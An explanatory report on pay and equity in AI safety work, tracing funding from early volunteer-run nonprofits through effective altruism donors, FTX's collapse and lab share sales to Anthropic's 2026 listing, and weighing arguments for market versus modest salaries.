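# Pay and company shares in AI safety work: from volunteers to market salaries and lab equity

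## How AI safety work has been paid, from volunteers to shareholders

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either through misuse or because a system pursues aims its makers never intended. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study what happens inside them, and look for ways to supervise systems that may come to outperform their supervisors. Others work on law and policy. They work at universities, nonprofits, government bodies and, increasingly, frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

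In the 2000s the AI safety field consisted of a few modestly paid nonprofit staff and some volunteers. By the end of 2026 many safety researchers earned technology industry salaries, and some held lab shares worth tens of millions of dollars. People in the field disagree about whether this is healthy. Some want safety organisations to pay the market rate, meaning what a person could earn in the best comparable job elsewhere, although they differ on whether that job is at a university, a software company or a lab. Others would keep salaries modest. People also disagree about whether someone worried about AI should accept a lab's salary and shares, perhaps to give much of the proceeds away, or refuse any stake in a company whose safety they may have to judge.

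### Volunteers, fellows and a hotel in Blackpool

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its first aim was to build advanced AI quickly. Within a few years Yudkowsky concluded that such a system could be catastrophic unless its builders first worked out how to give it safe goals, and the institute turned to that problem instead. It had few employees and relied on volunteers. In the summer of 2009, fifteen readers of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started that year, moved into a large house in Santa Clara, California, to study and work on the institute's projects. Anna Salamon, a staff member at the institute, then opened the arrangement, which was closer to a residency than a job, to visiting fellows on a rolling basis.

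Those who were paid earned little by local standards. In its tax return for 2009, the institute reported paying Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, less than $100,000. That was a good wage for the United States but unremarkable for a programmer in Silicon Valley. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

Much of the money that later turned such work into a profession came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Its early members were best known for giving part of their income to charities that fight malaria and other diseases of poverty, but a growing number came to believe that reducing the risk from advanced AI would do more good for each dollar. The movement's largest donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Their grant-making organisation,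 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and EA itself, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). MIRI received a small share of this, $500,000 in 2016 and a three-year grant of $3.75 million in 2017, but it mattered a good deal to an organisation of its size.

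Many people who wanted to work on AI safety still had neither a job nor a grant. Greg Colbourn, a British supporter of effective altruism (EA), bought a seventeen-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a seaside town in north-west England where property is cheap. In 2018 he offered free room and board there for up to two years to people studying or working on EA projects, including AI safety. Someone willing to live at the EA Hotel, as it was called, could study machine learning full time without earning anything.

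### OpenAI and the arrival of technology-industry pay

By then at least one nonprofit was already paying on a different scale. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers, and the stated aim of developing AI to benefit humanity. It had to compete with Google and Facebook for staff. In 2018, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* reported from its tax filing that OpenAI had paid its top researcher, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Ian Goodfellow, who joined in March of that year, received more than $800,000, an annual rate of nearly $1 million.

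Both men had come from Google, and Sutskever told the newspaper that he had turned down offers worth several times what he accepted. Metz also calculated that DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had staff costs of $345,000 per employee in 2016, based on a total of $138 million for about 400 employees. OpenAI's most expensive researchers had therefore taken a pay cut relative to a rival AI laboratory, but they were extraordinarily well paid compared with staff at any other charity. Neither man was a safety specialist in the sense that MIRI's staff were, but OpenAI also hired such specialists in the same labour market.

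A nonprofit could not offer its employees ownership, since a charity has no shareholders. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company beneath the nonprofit, OpenAI LP, in which both investors and employees could hold a financial interest. Under what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" arrangement, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing and on attracting and keeping talented people. From then on its researchers, including those who worked on safety, could become rich if the company succeeded. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped structure with a more conventional company that issues ordinary shares.

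Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on safety there, founded Anthropic as a company in 2021, so it could offer shares from the start. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had donated to MIRI and similar groups for years, led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz was also an early investor. Both men were by then funding AI safety as owners as well as donors.

### The boom of 2021–2022 and the collapse of FTX

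Donors' wealth rose steeply at about the same time. In July 2021 Benjamin Todd, then head of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that people sympathetic to effective altruism had committed about $46 billion to the causes it favours. Most of this belonged to Moskovitz and Tuna and to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The wealth was on paper, and its owners meant to give it away over many years, but organisations began to plan as though money would no longer limit their work. An argument followed about how much they should pay their staff.

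In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX and publicly supported effective altruism, launched the FTX Future Fund with his colleagues. They intended to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. By the end of June the fund's staff had committed about $132 million, including grants to individuals who wanted to start work on AI safety. Bankman-Fried's group also invested about $500 million in Anthropic in April 2022.

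FTX failed within a few days that November, after customers rushed to withdraw deposits that the exchange no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Grantees who were counting on promised money did not get it, and some who had already received theirs faced demands to return it. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several EA organisations, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. The estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

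OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. Investors began putting large sums into the labs just after AI safety had lost its second-largest source of charitable funding.

### What nonprofits paid between 2019 and 2023

The best figures for nonprofit pay across these years come from Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. American nonprofits must file a yearly tax return, Form 990, that discloses what they paid certain people. Kidd collected these disclosures for many AI safety and EA organisations for 2019 to 2023 while MATS was reviewing its own salaries. For 2023, he put the most common level of pay at about $178,000. He concluded that these organisations paid well but unevenly and that, for example, Redwood Research and FAR AI, two research nonprofits of similar size, paid different amounts for equivalent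 roles. He suspected that this was mainly due to how much funding each organisation had.

The data leave out a large part of the workforce. Form 990 covers officers, directors, trustees and key employees, and the best-paid other staff who earn more than $100,000. Kidd thought the missing people made little difference to the yearly medians, because the figures he had followed a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape with a long tail of high earners that is common for incomes. The curve peaks far above $100,000, which suggests that the threshold does not cut off a large part of the group he observed. But that group was selected by rank. An organisation names at most five employees outside its leadership, so a nonprofit of forty people would usually not list a junior researcher on $110,000. The $178,000 is therefore better read as the pay of senior staff than as the pay of a typical employee.

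Two of Kidd's choices also affect the figures for the highest-paid staff. He left out OpenAI's nonprofit, reasoning that it was not an AI safety charity and that its best-paid people worked for its subsidiary. He included the nonprofit arm of Open Philanthropy, although its highest earners were probably paid by a separate company and so not listed on the nonprofit's tax return.

Even with these limits, pay has clearly risen since the Singularity Institute paid its leading researcher less than $100,000. Fourteen years later, senior staff at such organisations commonly earned nearly twice as much. Inflation accounts for less than half of the rise.

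### Pay at the labs in 2025 and 2026

Pay at AI labs had meanwhile risen much higher. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough annual figures of about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, about $1 million for most researchers at a frontier lab, and more than $30 million for a few stars. The evidence is weaker for the higher figures. The postdoctoral figure is based on survey data from the US National Science Foundation. The lab figure comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, and refers to mid-level researchers at OpenAI. For the stars, Epoch AI relied on press reports, and it treats the best-known of these, that Meta offered $100 million to researchers at OpenAI, as an allegation.

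These figures cover AI researchers in general, and safety researchers may earn less or more, so the comparison is rough. A mid-level lab researcher in 2026 received five to six times what Kidd found was usual for senior nonprofit staff in 2023. Some of that gap reflects three years of rising pay, but the gap would be larger between people of equal seniority.

Epoch AI explains the spread in researchers' pay by what the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect, in which small differences in ability produce large differences in income. The best-paid researchers are therefore not necessarily hundreds of times better than the rest. The effect requires that one person's work reach a very large market, and that a greater number of slightly weaker people be a poor substitute for that person. The first condition is easy to meet because an improvement to a model reaches everyone who uses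 it, close to a billion people in the case of ChatGPT. The second follows from the scarcity of computing power. Suppose that a lab can run only ten large experiments at once, and that a very good researcher can draw useful insights from two of them and a star from three. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they tend to find the same two insights, so the lab will pay a great deal for the person who finds the third. Competition between labs raises pay further, as do the trade secrets that researchers carry from one employer to the next.

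On this account, a salary mainly reflects what a lab stands to gain commercially from someone's work, and is a poor guide to how much that person could contribute to safety. A safety researcher whose findings nobody could sell might be worth far less to a lab than an equally able colleague who makes models cheaper to train. Epoch AI does not test whether labs actually pay the two differently.

### How shares become money

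A large part of pay at the labs is equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Equity usually comes as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today, so it is worth the difference between that price and what the share eventually sells for. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself.

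In both cases, the employee gains ownership of the promised equity gradually, on a schedule called vesting, which commonly takes four years in American technology companies. Someone who resigns halfway through normally keeps what has vested and forfeits the rest.

Vested shares can still be hard to sell, because a private company's shares are not traded on a stock exchange and the company generally restricts sales to outsiders. Wilson (2026) notes in *AI liquidity* that employees may also owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay the bill. The usual remedy is a tender offer, an organised sale in which the company lets current and sometimes former staff sell a limited number of shares to investors or back to the company.

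Private share sales had made many lab employees wealthy well before any lab reached the stock market. Wilson, drawing on reporting by the technology publication *The Information*, estimates that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic raised about $14 billion from these sales in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI held at least eight sales in that period, and its employees received more than $9 billion. In the largest, in October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. In June 2026 OpenAI was planning another sale at a valuation of $730 billion.

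Anthropic, the younger company, arranged employee share sales less often. It ran its first buyback in May 2025, after investors had valued it at $58 billion, and arranged a second sale in early 2026, after a funding round at $350 billion. By the end of May 2026, new investors were buying in at a valuation of $900 billion. A share that an employee kept for those twelve months would have increased severalfold in value, even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued.

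### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that buyers took 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the initial public offering (IPO), for about $93.5 billion. The widely quoted figure of $81 billion leaves out the 147 million shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Nearly all the money went to Anthropic, because existing shareholders sold only about 24 million shares in the offering, worth about $2 billion.

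Press reports valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, but the roughly 13.4 billion shares in existence after the offering were worth only $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The higher figure presumably also includes shares that Anthropic will have to issue when employees exercise their options and to meet its other commitments.

The estimate that dominated coverage of the staff was that employees held $232 billion between them, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 people (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). That total may include the seven co-founders, who each held about $19.9 billion. If it includes their combined $139 billion, everyone else would average less than $18 million.

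The $44 million average excludes the founders, according to a second article by Fore (2026), *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*. The company's own filing can be used to check this. According to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, Anthropic disclosed that employees held around 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the offer price of $83, each option was worth about $80 after subtracting the purchase price, so the options were worth $144 billion and the other awards $91 billion. Together they come to $235 billion, which matches Fore's total within rounding without adding the founders' stakes. The larger figure of about $430 billion that also circulated covers employees and founders together at the first day's closing price.

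The $44 million appears to include every outstanding option and award, vested or not, and is before tax. Some of the awards may belong to former employees, while the 5,300 are all current employees.

Above all, $44 million is a mean, which a few very large holdings pull upwards. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026) gives numbers similar to the investment firm Hill's estimates: about 5,100 employees with more than $1 million, 2,800 with more than $10 million and 600 with more than $100 million. The median is the holding of the person in the middle, who ranks about 2,650th among 5,300 people. That is 150 places above the $10 million line, so the typical employee probably held a little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the mean.

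The spread largely reflects when people joined. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff had been there for less than two years, and most of them joined after the share price had risen a long way. The reported estimates cover the whole company and do not separate safety researchers from engineers or salespeople. A safety researcher who joined in 2021 or 2022 could well be among the 600, while one who joined in 2026 is more likely to be near or below the middle.

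All these sums change with the share price, which moved sharply in the first two weeks. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed its first day at $97.17. By the next evening it had dropped to $88.30 (MarketWatch, *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). It fell below the offer price the following week, then recovered on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December it traded at nearly $120 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026) and closed at a record high, up 8.3% (the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高*, 2026). The table applies each price to the same 2.9 billion options and awards, starting from Fore's total.

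| Date (2026) | Share price | Implied mean per non-founder employee | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $44 million | Anthropic |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $52 million | Cameron |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $47 million | MarketWatch |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $39 million | AiSeek |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $57 million | AiSeek |
| 3 December, early afternoon | $119.68 | $64 million | EconoTimes |

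The average employee's holding therefore rose on paper by about $25 million in the less than two weeks between the low and 3 December. That is about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate of a lab researcher's annual pay.

Employees could sell only a small part of their holdings at any of these prices. After a listing, insiders normally face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell most of their shares, so that a rush of sales does not push down the price. Many companies impose a single lock-up of about six months, but Anthropic chose to release shares in stages. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), its non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 10% of the shares and rights they held as a group from the first day of trading. That came to about 315 million shares.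 Fore reports that another 35% of non-founders' stock can be sold after the company publishes its results for 2026, and the rest follows in stages over the next year.

Other locked-up shares can be sold sooner, on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. MarketWatch calculates that by 2 February about 1.6 billion shares will have become eligible for sale, in addition to those sold in the offering. Its columnist Michael Kramer, a fund manager, expects the extra supply to put downward pressure on the price. Nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold on the first day.

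A tenth of the mean employee holding is worth $4.4 million at the offer price, and a tenth of a holding near the median is worth a little over $1 million before tax. AsiaOne reports that the restriction prevents many employees from selling or donating most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Most of the wealth of Anthropic's staff will therefore still depend on the company's share price through the winter.

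The shares give their holders much more money than power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies must file before selling shares to the public, describes several classes of stock. An ordinary Class A share has one vote. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the total vote on most matters that go to shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders also receive their own class of shares, Class E, which has no economic value and carries a vote only on certain limited questions.

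## The case for market salaries

Most people who argue for market salaries say that an organisation with plenty of money and few able applicants should pay up to what a better hire would add to its work, even when that is well above what charities usually pay. They do not ask nonprofits to match the $1 million or so that a mid-level lab researcher earns, which hardly any could afford. They developed the argument within effective altruism, mostly between 2017 and 2022, and had AI safety groups in mind among other employers.

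### More money than people

The argument starts from the claim that able people are scarcer than money. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd compared effective altruism's $46 billion in committed wealth with its roughly 7,400 active members. His simplified calculation assumes that donors employ 30% of 7,500 people at an average cost of $100,000, or $225 million a year. A $50 billion fund can pay out about 2%, or $1 billion, every year without shrinking, so $775 million a year would go unused. With rough figures for 2015, the same calculation leaves $125 million unused. Todd called the surplus a funding overhang and thought it was largest in work on long-term risks such as AI and in building up the movement itself.

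Todd also estimated how large a donor he would give up to gain one additional capable person. For someone well suited to lead research, run a large project or evaluate grants, he would give up a donor giving more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For junior and supporting staff, the figure was between $400,000 and $4 million. By these estimates, if an extra $50,000 in salary persuades one such person to take a job, it is worth many times what it costs. Todd warned that he had estimated most of his figures off the top of his head.

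An employer has to pay salaries from its budget, however much good its work does. *Remuneration in effective altruism* (2022), by the researcher Stefan Schubert, argued that pay in the movement should on average be substantial, because its effect on recruitment and motivation would outweigh the cost. The head of the Happier Lives Institute, a small research charity, replied that a job might well be worth £1 million a year to the world, but that this was more than four times his whole budget. Schubert answered that funders decide how large budgets are and should take the value of better staff into account. His answer works for a funder with unspent money, but a charity whose funders disagree still has to choose between a higher salary and another employee.

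Some advocates also argued that employers should claim a talent shortage only if they cannot find people at competitive pay. An organisation that cannot fill a post while offering much less than candidates could earn elsewhere may simply be underpaying. On this view, many of the talent shortages that EA organisations reported were shortages of money, or of willingness to spend it.

### Who stays away when pay is low

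Low salaries keep some people out for reasons unrelated to ability or commitment. A person with student debt, young children or an ailing parent may be unable to take a job that a colleague with family money can easily afford. In 2017, 80,000 Hours put typical starting salaries at EA organisations at about $50,000 in the United States and £25,000 in Britain. By 2019 the better-paying ones offered new staff between $50,000 and $80,000 in expensive cities. Many recent graduates could live on that in San Francisco, at least for a while, but a parent with a mortgage might never apply, and the employer would not know it had lost a candidate.

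Low pay is most likely to deter experienced people, because they have more dependants and give up more income. In 2018, leaders of EA organisations said they most needed experts in government, policy or AI, and people skilled in management and operations. Meanwhile, well-qualified graduates were finding it very hard to get hired. Low pay would produce this pattern, but so would a young movement whose members had not had time to gain much experience.

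People disagree about how many candidates low pay excludes. One sceptic pointed out that $75,000 is a high salary in most of Europe, and suspected that few people need $150,000 and that most of them live in the most expensive American cities. He preferred to ask each applicant how much they needed and pay that amount. This would be cheaper than raising everyone's pay, but it would not reach people with heavy obligations who assume that a charity could never afford them. It would also reward applicants who exaggerate their needs, and it works best when colleagues do not know each other's salaries.

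### What willingness to accept low pay measures

Employers might still prefer to pay low salaries if doing so attracted the right people. In a 2017 survey of EA leaders, one respondent doubted that raising salaries would do much to attract top talent, because "the most suitable candidates are also the most altruistic ones". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had found that some people needed much more pay than others "even when they buy heavily into the mission", partly because they were at different stages of their careers.

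The difficulty is that acceptance of a low salary has two possible causes. Suppose that a candidate takes a job if *w* + *m* ≥ *o*, where *w* is the salary, *m* is the amount of income the candidate would give up for the sake of the mission, and *o* is the best outside offer. An organisation offers $90,000 to three people:

| Candidate | Best outside offer | Would give up for the mission | Accepts $90,000? |
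|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $70,000 | Yes |
| B | $85,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| C | $150,000 | $40,000 | No |

C would give up eight times as much as B, but the employer sees that A and B are willing and C is not, and may conclude that C cares least. C would accept an offer of $110,000. The lower the salary, the larger the share of candidates who are either exceptionally devoted or have no better offer, and the employer cannot easily tell which. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the terms of an offer disproportionately attract the people the employer least wants.

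The argument depends on outside offers reflecting ability in the job, which is truer of some jobs than of others. Software engineers and managers do similar work wherever they go, but an outstanding specialist in the theory of AI risk may have few commercial offers. An organisation that hires such specialists loses less by paying modestly than one that needs engineers.

Willingness to make sacrifices is also only part of what these organisations want. In a comment on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations*, Schubert cited research led by the psychologist Lucius Caviola, which found that among the general public, willingness to give to others is only weakly related to caring about choosing the most effective way to help. So someone willing to live on very little might still choose research priorities badly. The relation could be stronger or weaker among applicants to these organisations,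 who are an unusual group. But the employers did not seem to think they lacked devotion. When asked in surveys in 2017 and 2018 to name up to six skills the movement needed more of, none of them chose enthusiasm for effective altruism.

The head of the Happier Lives Institute was not persuaded. A person who promises excellent work but will leave unless paid $150,000 sounded to him more like a corporate lawyer than an altruist. A later commenter replied that such a person might want the money to give it away. If so, the employer is partly paying for the employee's donations, and would need to believe that the employee will choose good ones.

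### Urgency and the cost of spending too little

Urgency is another reason to pay market salaries. A software engineer who writes as RobertM, and who was then donating to MIRI, published *Considerations on compensation* (2021) after Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, announced that it would pay about 70% of what large technology companies offered. RobertM treated those companies' pay as the market rate and saw no good reason for an organisation with ample money to pay less. If advanced AI might arrive within a few decades, an extra month spent looking for an engineer is itself a loss. He guessed that the United States had at most a few tens of thousands of engineers who shared the movement's aims, and many of them did not live near San Francisco or want to move there. Some were donating part of their high salaries, and better pay might persuade them to do the work themselves.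 People would also talk about a nonprofit that matched Google's pay, and it might reach engineers who had never heard of AI safety.

One commenter had turned down Google and Facebook several times for jobs that paid about half as much, and thought that Lightcone could hire all the engineers it wanted at 70% of market pay. RobertM replied that such people obviously exist, but that an organisation needs enough of them to be selective. Another commenter argued that an organisation can always raise salaries that start low but cannot easily cut ones that start high, a point that proved important a year later.

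The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, gave the best-known defence of spending more in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He recalled the Centre for Effective Altruism's first office, in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's, where about a dozen people worked in 2013 and lunch was always cheap baguettes and hummus. Salaries started at £15,000 a year before tax, and the centre could pay them at first only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. He estimated that by 2022 a 5% return on the movement's wealth would be about $2 billion a year, more than anyone knew how to spend well.

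MacAskill wanted the movement to adopt an attitude he called "judicious ambition". He thought the movement could fail by commission, for example by funding harmful projects or damaging the culture that had made it valuable, or by omission, by being too timid to use the money it had. He considered omission more likely because its losses are harder to see, and nobody criticises people for organisations they never started.

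MacAskill said that frugality had become less valuable relative to saving time and raising productivity, though salaries were only part of his subject and he did not propose a figure. He thought early effective altruism had mostly attracted people who were willing to live very cheaply, and had put off others who could contribute a great deal. He also noted that investors persuade entrepreneurs to take risks by offering enormous rewards, whereas the founder of a hugely successful charity would still earn far less than the founder of Uber, even if salaries in the movement rose steeply. He took the dangers of extravagance seriously, and accepted that living on rice and beans is good evidence of moral motivation because it is harder for someone who is faking.

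### When a more expensive hire is worth it

With $1 million a year, an organisation can employ ten people at $100,000 or between six and seven at $150,000. To get the same amount of work done, each of the better-paid employees must do 1.5 times as much, which is the ratio of the two salaries.

Other costs lower that ratio. If each employee also needs $50,000 in benefits, office space and management, the total costs are $150,000 and $200,000, and the more expensive person has to accomplish only a third more. For a researcher who uses several hundred thousand dollars of computing a year, the difference in salary hardly matters.

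Two other considerations raise the amount that better-paid staff must accomplish to justify their salaries. Some of the people hired at $150,000 would have come for $100,000, and paying them more may not make them any better at the job. If half the staff accomplish only as much as an ordinary hire, the other half must accomplish twice as much for the average to reach 1.5 times. Existing employees may also expect a raise. Suppose nine people earn $100,000 each and the organisation hires a tenth at $150,000. If it then raises everyone to the same salary, the new hire adds $600,000 to the annual salary bill, six times the cost of hiring someone at the old salary. The raises may still be worth something if they keep good people from leaving. About a third of the EA leaders surveyed in 2017 worried that paying a new hire more would oblige them to pay existing staff more.

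A ratio of 1.5 is plausible for a research lead or a director, because candidates for such posts differ widely and two adequate directors cannot replace an excellent one. It is more plausible still if nobody suitable would take the job at the lower salary, because the alternative is then an empty post. It is also more plausible when experienced managers are scarce, because six people need less supervision than ten. The ratio is much harder to justify for a junior post that attracts dozens of applicants of similar quality. Higher pay also does not help an employer that cannot tell which applicants are better, unless it improves the whole pool.

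The answer also depends on which market the employer is trying to match. One proposal from the EA debate was to offer about $100,000 to someone who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit or $150,000 in business. To justify the higher salary, that person would have to accomplish a third more than at the nonprofit rate. Senior nonprofit staff usually earned $178,000 in 2023, while Epoch AI estimates pay of $1 million for most frontier lab researchers. Matching the labs would therefore require each person to accomplish 5.6 times as much. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier object to bidding for a few stars. They want universities and mission-driven laboratories to support researchers at every level instead, perhaps with money from the same billionaires who back the technology companies.

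### After FTX

The funding that made high salaries look affordable came largely from one company, FTX. In May 2022 MacAskill calculated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion at a cost of about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Almost all of that was the fortunes of FTX's co-founders Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang, which MacAskill put at $24 billion and $5.9 billion. He thought the return would still be well above 10 to 1 for someone who doubted that such a success could recur. Both he and Todd had warned that the FTX money might not last, and Todd wrote in 2021 that the company's value could easily fall by 80%.

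FTX failed that November, and within days *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* noted that effective altruism had substantially less money than a week earlier. Todd's arithmetic still showed an overhang. Without the $16.5 billion he had attributed to the FTX founders, a $50 billion fund shrinks to $33.5 billion and yields $670 million a year, about three times the $225 million wage bill in his example. But his calculation counted wealth that donors meant to give away over decades, and organisations pay their staff from this year's grants. Shares in Meta, the source of most of Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, also lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for work on long-term risks until January 2023, then set a higher bar for them.

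The people who had made the case for spending revised their views on FTX more than on salaries. 80,000 Hours (2023) regretted having presented Bankman-Fried as a good example of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Todd concluded in *My updates after FTX* that effective altruism attracts some dangerous people and should assume they make up more than 1% of the total. A stricter test of motives based on frugality would not have caught Bankman-Fried. Six months before the collapse, MacAskill had praised him for driving a Toyota Corolla, which was little sacrifice for someone who could buy any car.

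Support for better pay survived the FTX bankruptcy. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) quotes the blogger Ozy Brennan, who in early 2024 still wanted EA charities to pay well above the nonprofit average, but insisted that they get as much as possible out of every dollar. The usual salary of $178,000 for senior staff also dates from 2023, the first full year after the bankruptcy. The arguments about exclusion and adverse selection never depended on Bankman-Fried's money, but organisations could no longer be sure that they could pay more without employing fewer people.

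### The argument since 2025

Anthropic's rise may restore that assurance. In December 2025, when investors were discussing a valuation of $300 billion, Jeff Kaufman, a longtime donor who usually gives away half his income, considered donating from his savings as well. He explained in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) that many Anthropic employees shared the movement's outlook and might soon give it billions of dollars. Money given earlier would probably do more good, because the projects he favoured would later be less short of money. Anthropic's employees still cannot sell most of their shares, so a nonprofit that raised its salaries now would be relying on donations that have not arrived, much as others did in 2022.

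The Princeton economist Seema Jayachandran reopened the question of pay the same month, in *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* (2025). Her example was GiveWell, which does not work on AI, but the discussion also involved Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. She wished all nonprofits paid more. Since they do not, she thought an organisation that pays more than its peers does good if it attracts people from business or can use someone's talents better than their current employer, but does harm if people stay for the money when they could accomplish more elsewhere. She knew of two recent cases in which a nonprofit had tried to recruit someone from GiveWell or the Gates Foundation. Both candidates were very attracted to the job, but neither nonprofit could match their salary without also raising the pay of other staff, and the candidates were not enough better than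 the next-best ones to justify the expense.

A former chief economist of the research organisation IDinsight replied that funders almost always pay more than the groups they fund, and had steadily drawn away talented staff. He said that foundations have more money, while charities must publish their top salaries and fear that donors will object. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker said that his employer had begun to offer severance pay to staff who leave voluntarily, partly so that high salaries would not keep them from leaving. He added that several colleagues had gone to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits. A GiveWell employee said that his organisation compares its pay with that of employers that do similar work and hire similar people. The effect on other charities is not a factor in its written policy.

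One commenter thought the larger loss was of talented people who never enter the sector because they cannot afford the pay cut. Another replied that almost all of them could afford it, since a typical researcher at an American nonprofit earns more than the national median. The first conceded that few would face hardship, but said that debt, children and city rents could still rule out the move.

The case for market salaries is much weaker if most of the extra recruits come from other charities. *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* describes how organisations can end up paying far more for the same staff, because each gains by outbidding the others for the best people. If every employer in a field raised salaries from $100,000 to $150,000 and nobody new joined, $1 million would pay for a third less work. Jayachandran suggested that GiveWell and Coefficient Giving publish figures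 on their employees' previous and later jobs and salaries, and ask staff whether they would otherwise have taken a better-paid job in business or a worse-paid one at a charity.

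## The case for modest salaries

Most people who argue for modest salaries do not want low ones. James Özden made this clear in a correction to his 2022 post on the dangers of high salaries, which Schubert had answered. He objected to organisations that regularly paid more than $150,000, or more than 120% of the pay for a similar role in business. He did not mind jobs that paid about $80,000, and thought everyone should earn enough to support themselves and their dependants.

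These two limits affect different people. 80,000 Hours advertised a job for an operations specialist with one year's experience at £58,400. A friend of Özden's earned between £40,000 and £50,000 at a London law firm after two or three years of managing projects. By that comparison, the charity was offering 17% to 46% above the market rate, although the salary was far below $150,000. An engineer who earns $178,000, which *Ryan Kidd's quick takes* gives as the usual pay for senior nonprofit staff, is over the dollar limit. But if that engineer turned down $400,000 to take the job, they are earning less than half of what they could have. Some of the arguments for restraint count against only one of these two salaries.

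### Pay as a test of commitment

Özden's main worry was that high pay would attract people who cared less about doing good. Accepting a modest salary is a costly signal of commitment, because an uncommitted person would not give up the money. He thought commitment mattered in nearly every job at a small organisation. A less committed researcher might choose the most interesting questions over the most useful ones. A less committed operations manager might hire similar people, so that a small difference grew with each round of hiring. Özden had once watched two colleagues disrupt the work of ten others until some of the best staff nearly left. He had spent two and a half years in climate and animal protest groups on about £800 a month, less than the British minimum wage.

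This argument is stronger in AI safety than in many other fields, because it can take years to find out whether a line of research was useful. One commenter on LessWrong argued that people who come for the money will tend to produce work that looks important, such as papers and persuasive grant proposals, whether or not it helps. The commenter was happy to pay $100,000 or $125,000 in the San Francisco area, but did not want anyone who would refuse to work for less than $250,000 to have much influence over the direction of research. The commenter was less worried about engineers, who have less say over what to study. Another commenter suggested that $250,000 might be worth paying just to keep a capable researcher from helping a lab build dangerous systems. The first replied that the lab would easily find a replacement, and that a high salary would only hide the researcher's lack of interest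 in the problem.

Schubert doubted that willingness to accept less money reveals much, because Caviola's surveys had found only a weak correlation (about 0.24) between generosity and concern for effectiveness. If both traits are jointly normally distributed, someone in the more generous half of the population has a 58% chance of also being in the half that cares more about effectiveness, compared with 50% for someone chosen at random.

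Another commenter pointed out that 0.24 is a fairly large correlation for personality psychology. The researchers had built their questionnaires partly from the questions that best predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have made the correlation too high or too low. A similar measure of generosity gave 0.39, which would raise the 58% to 63%, but that would still be a weak filter.

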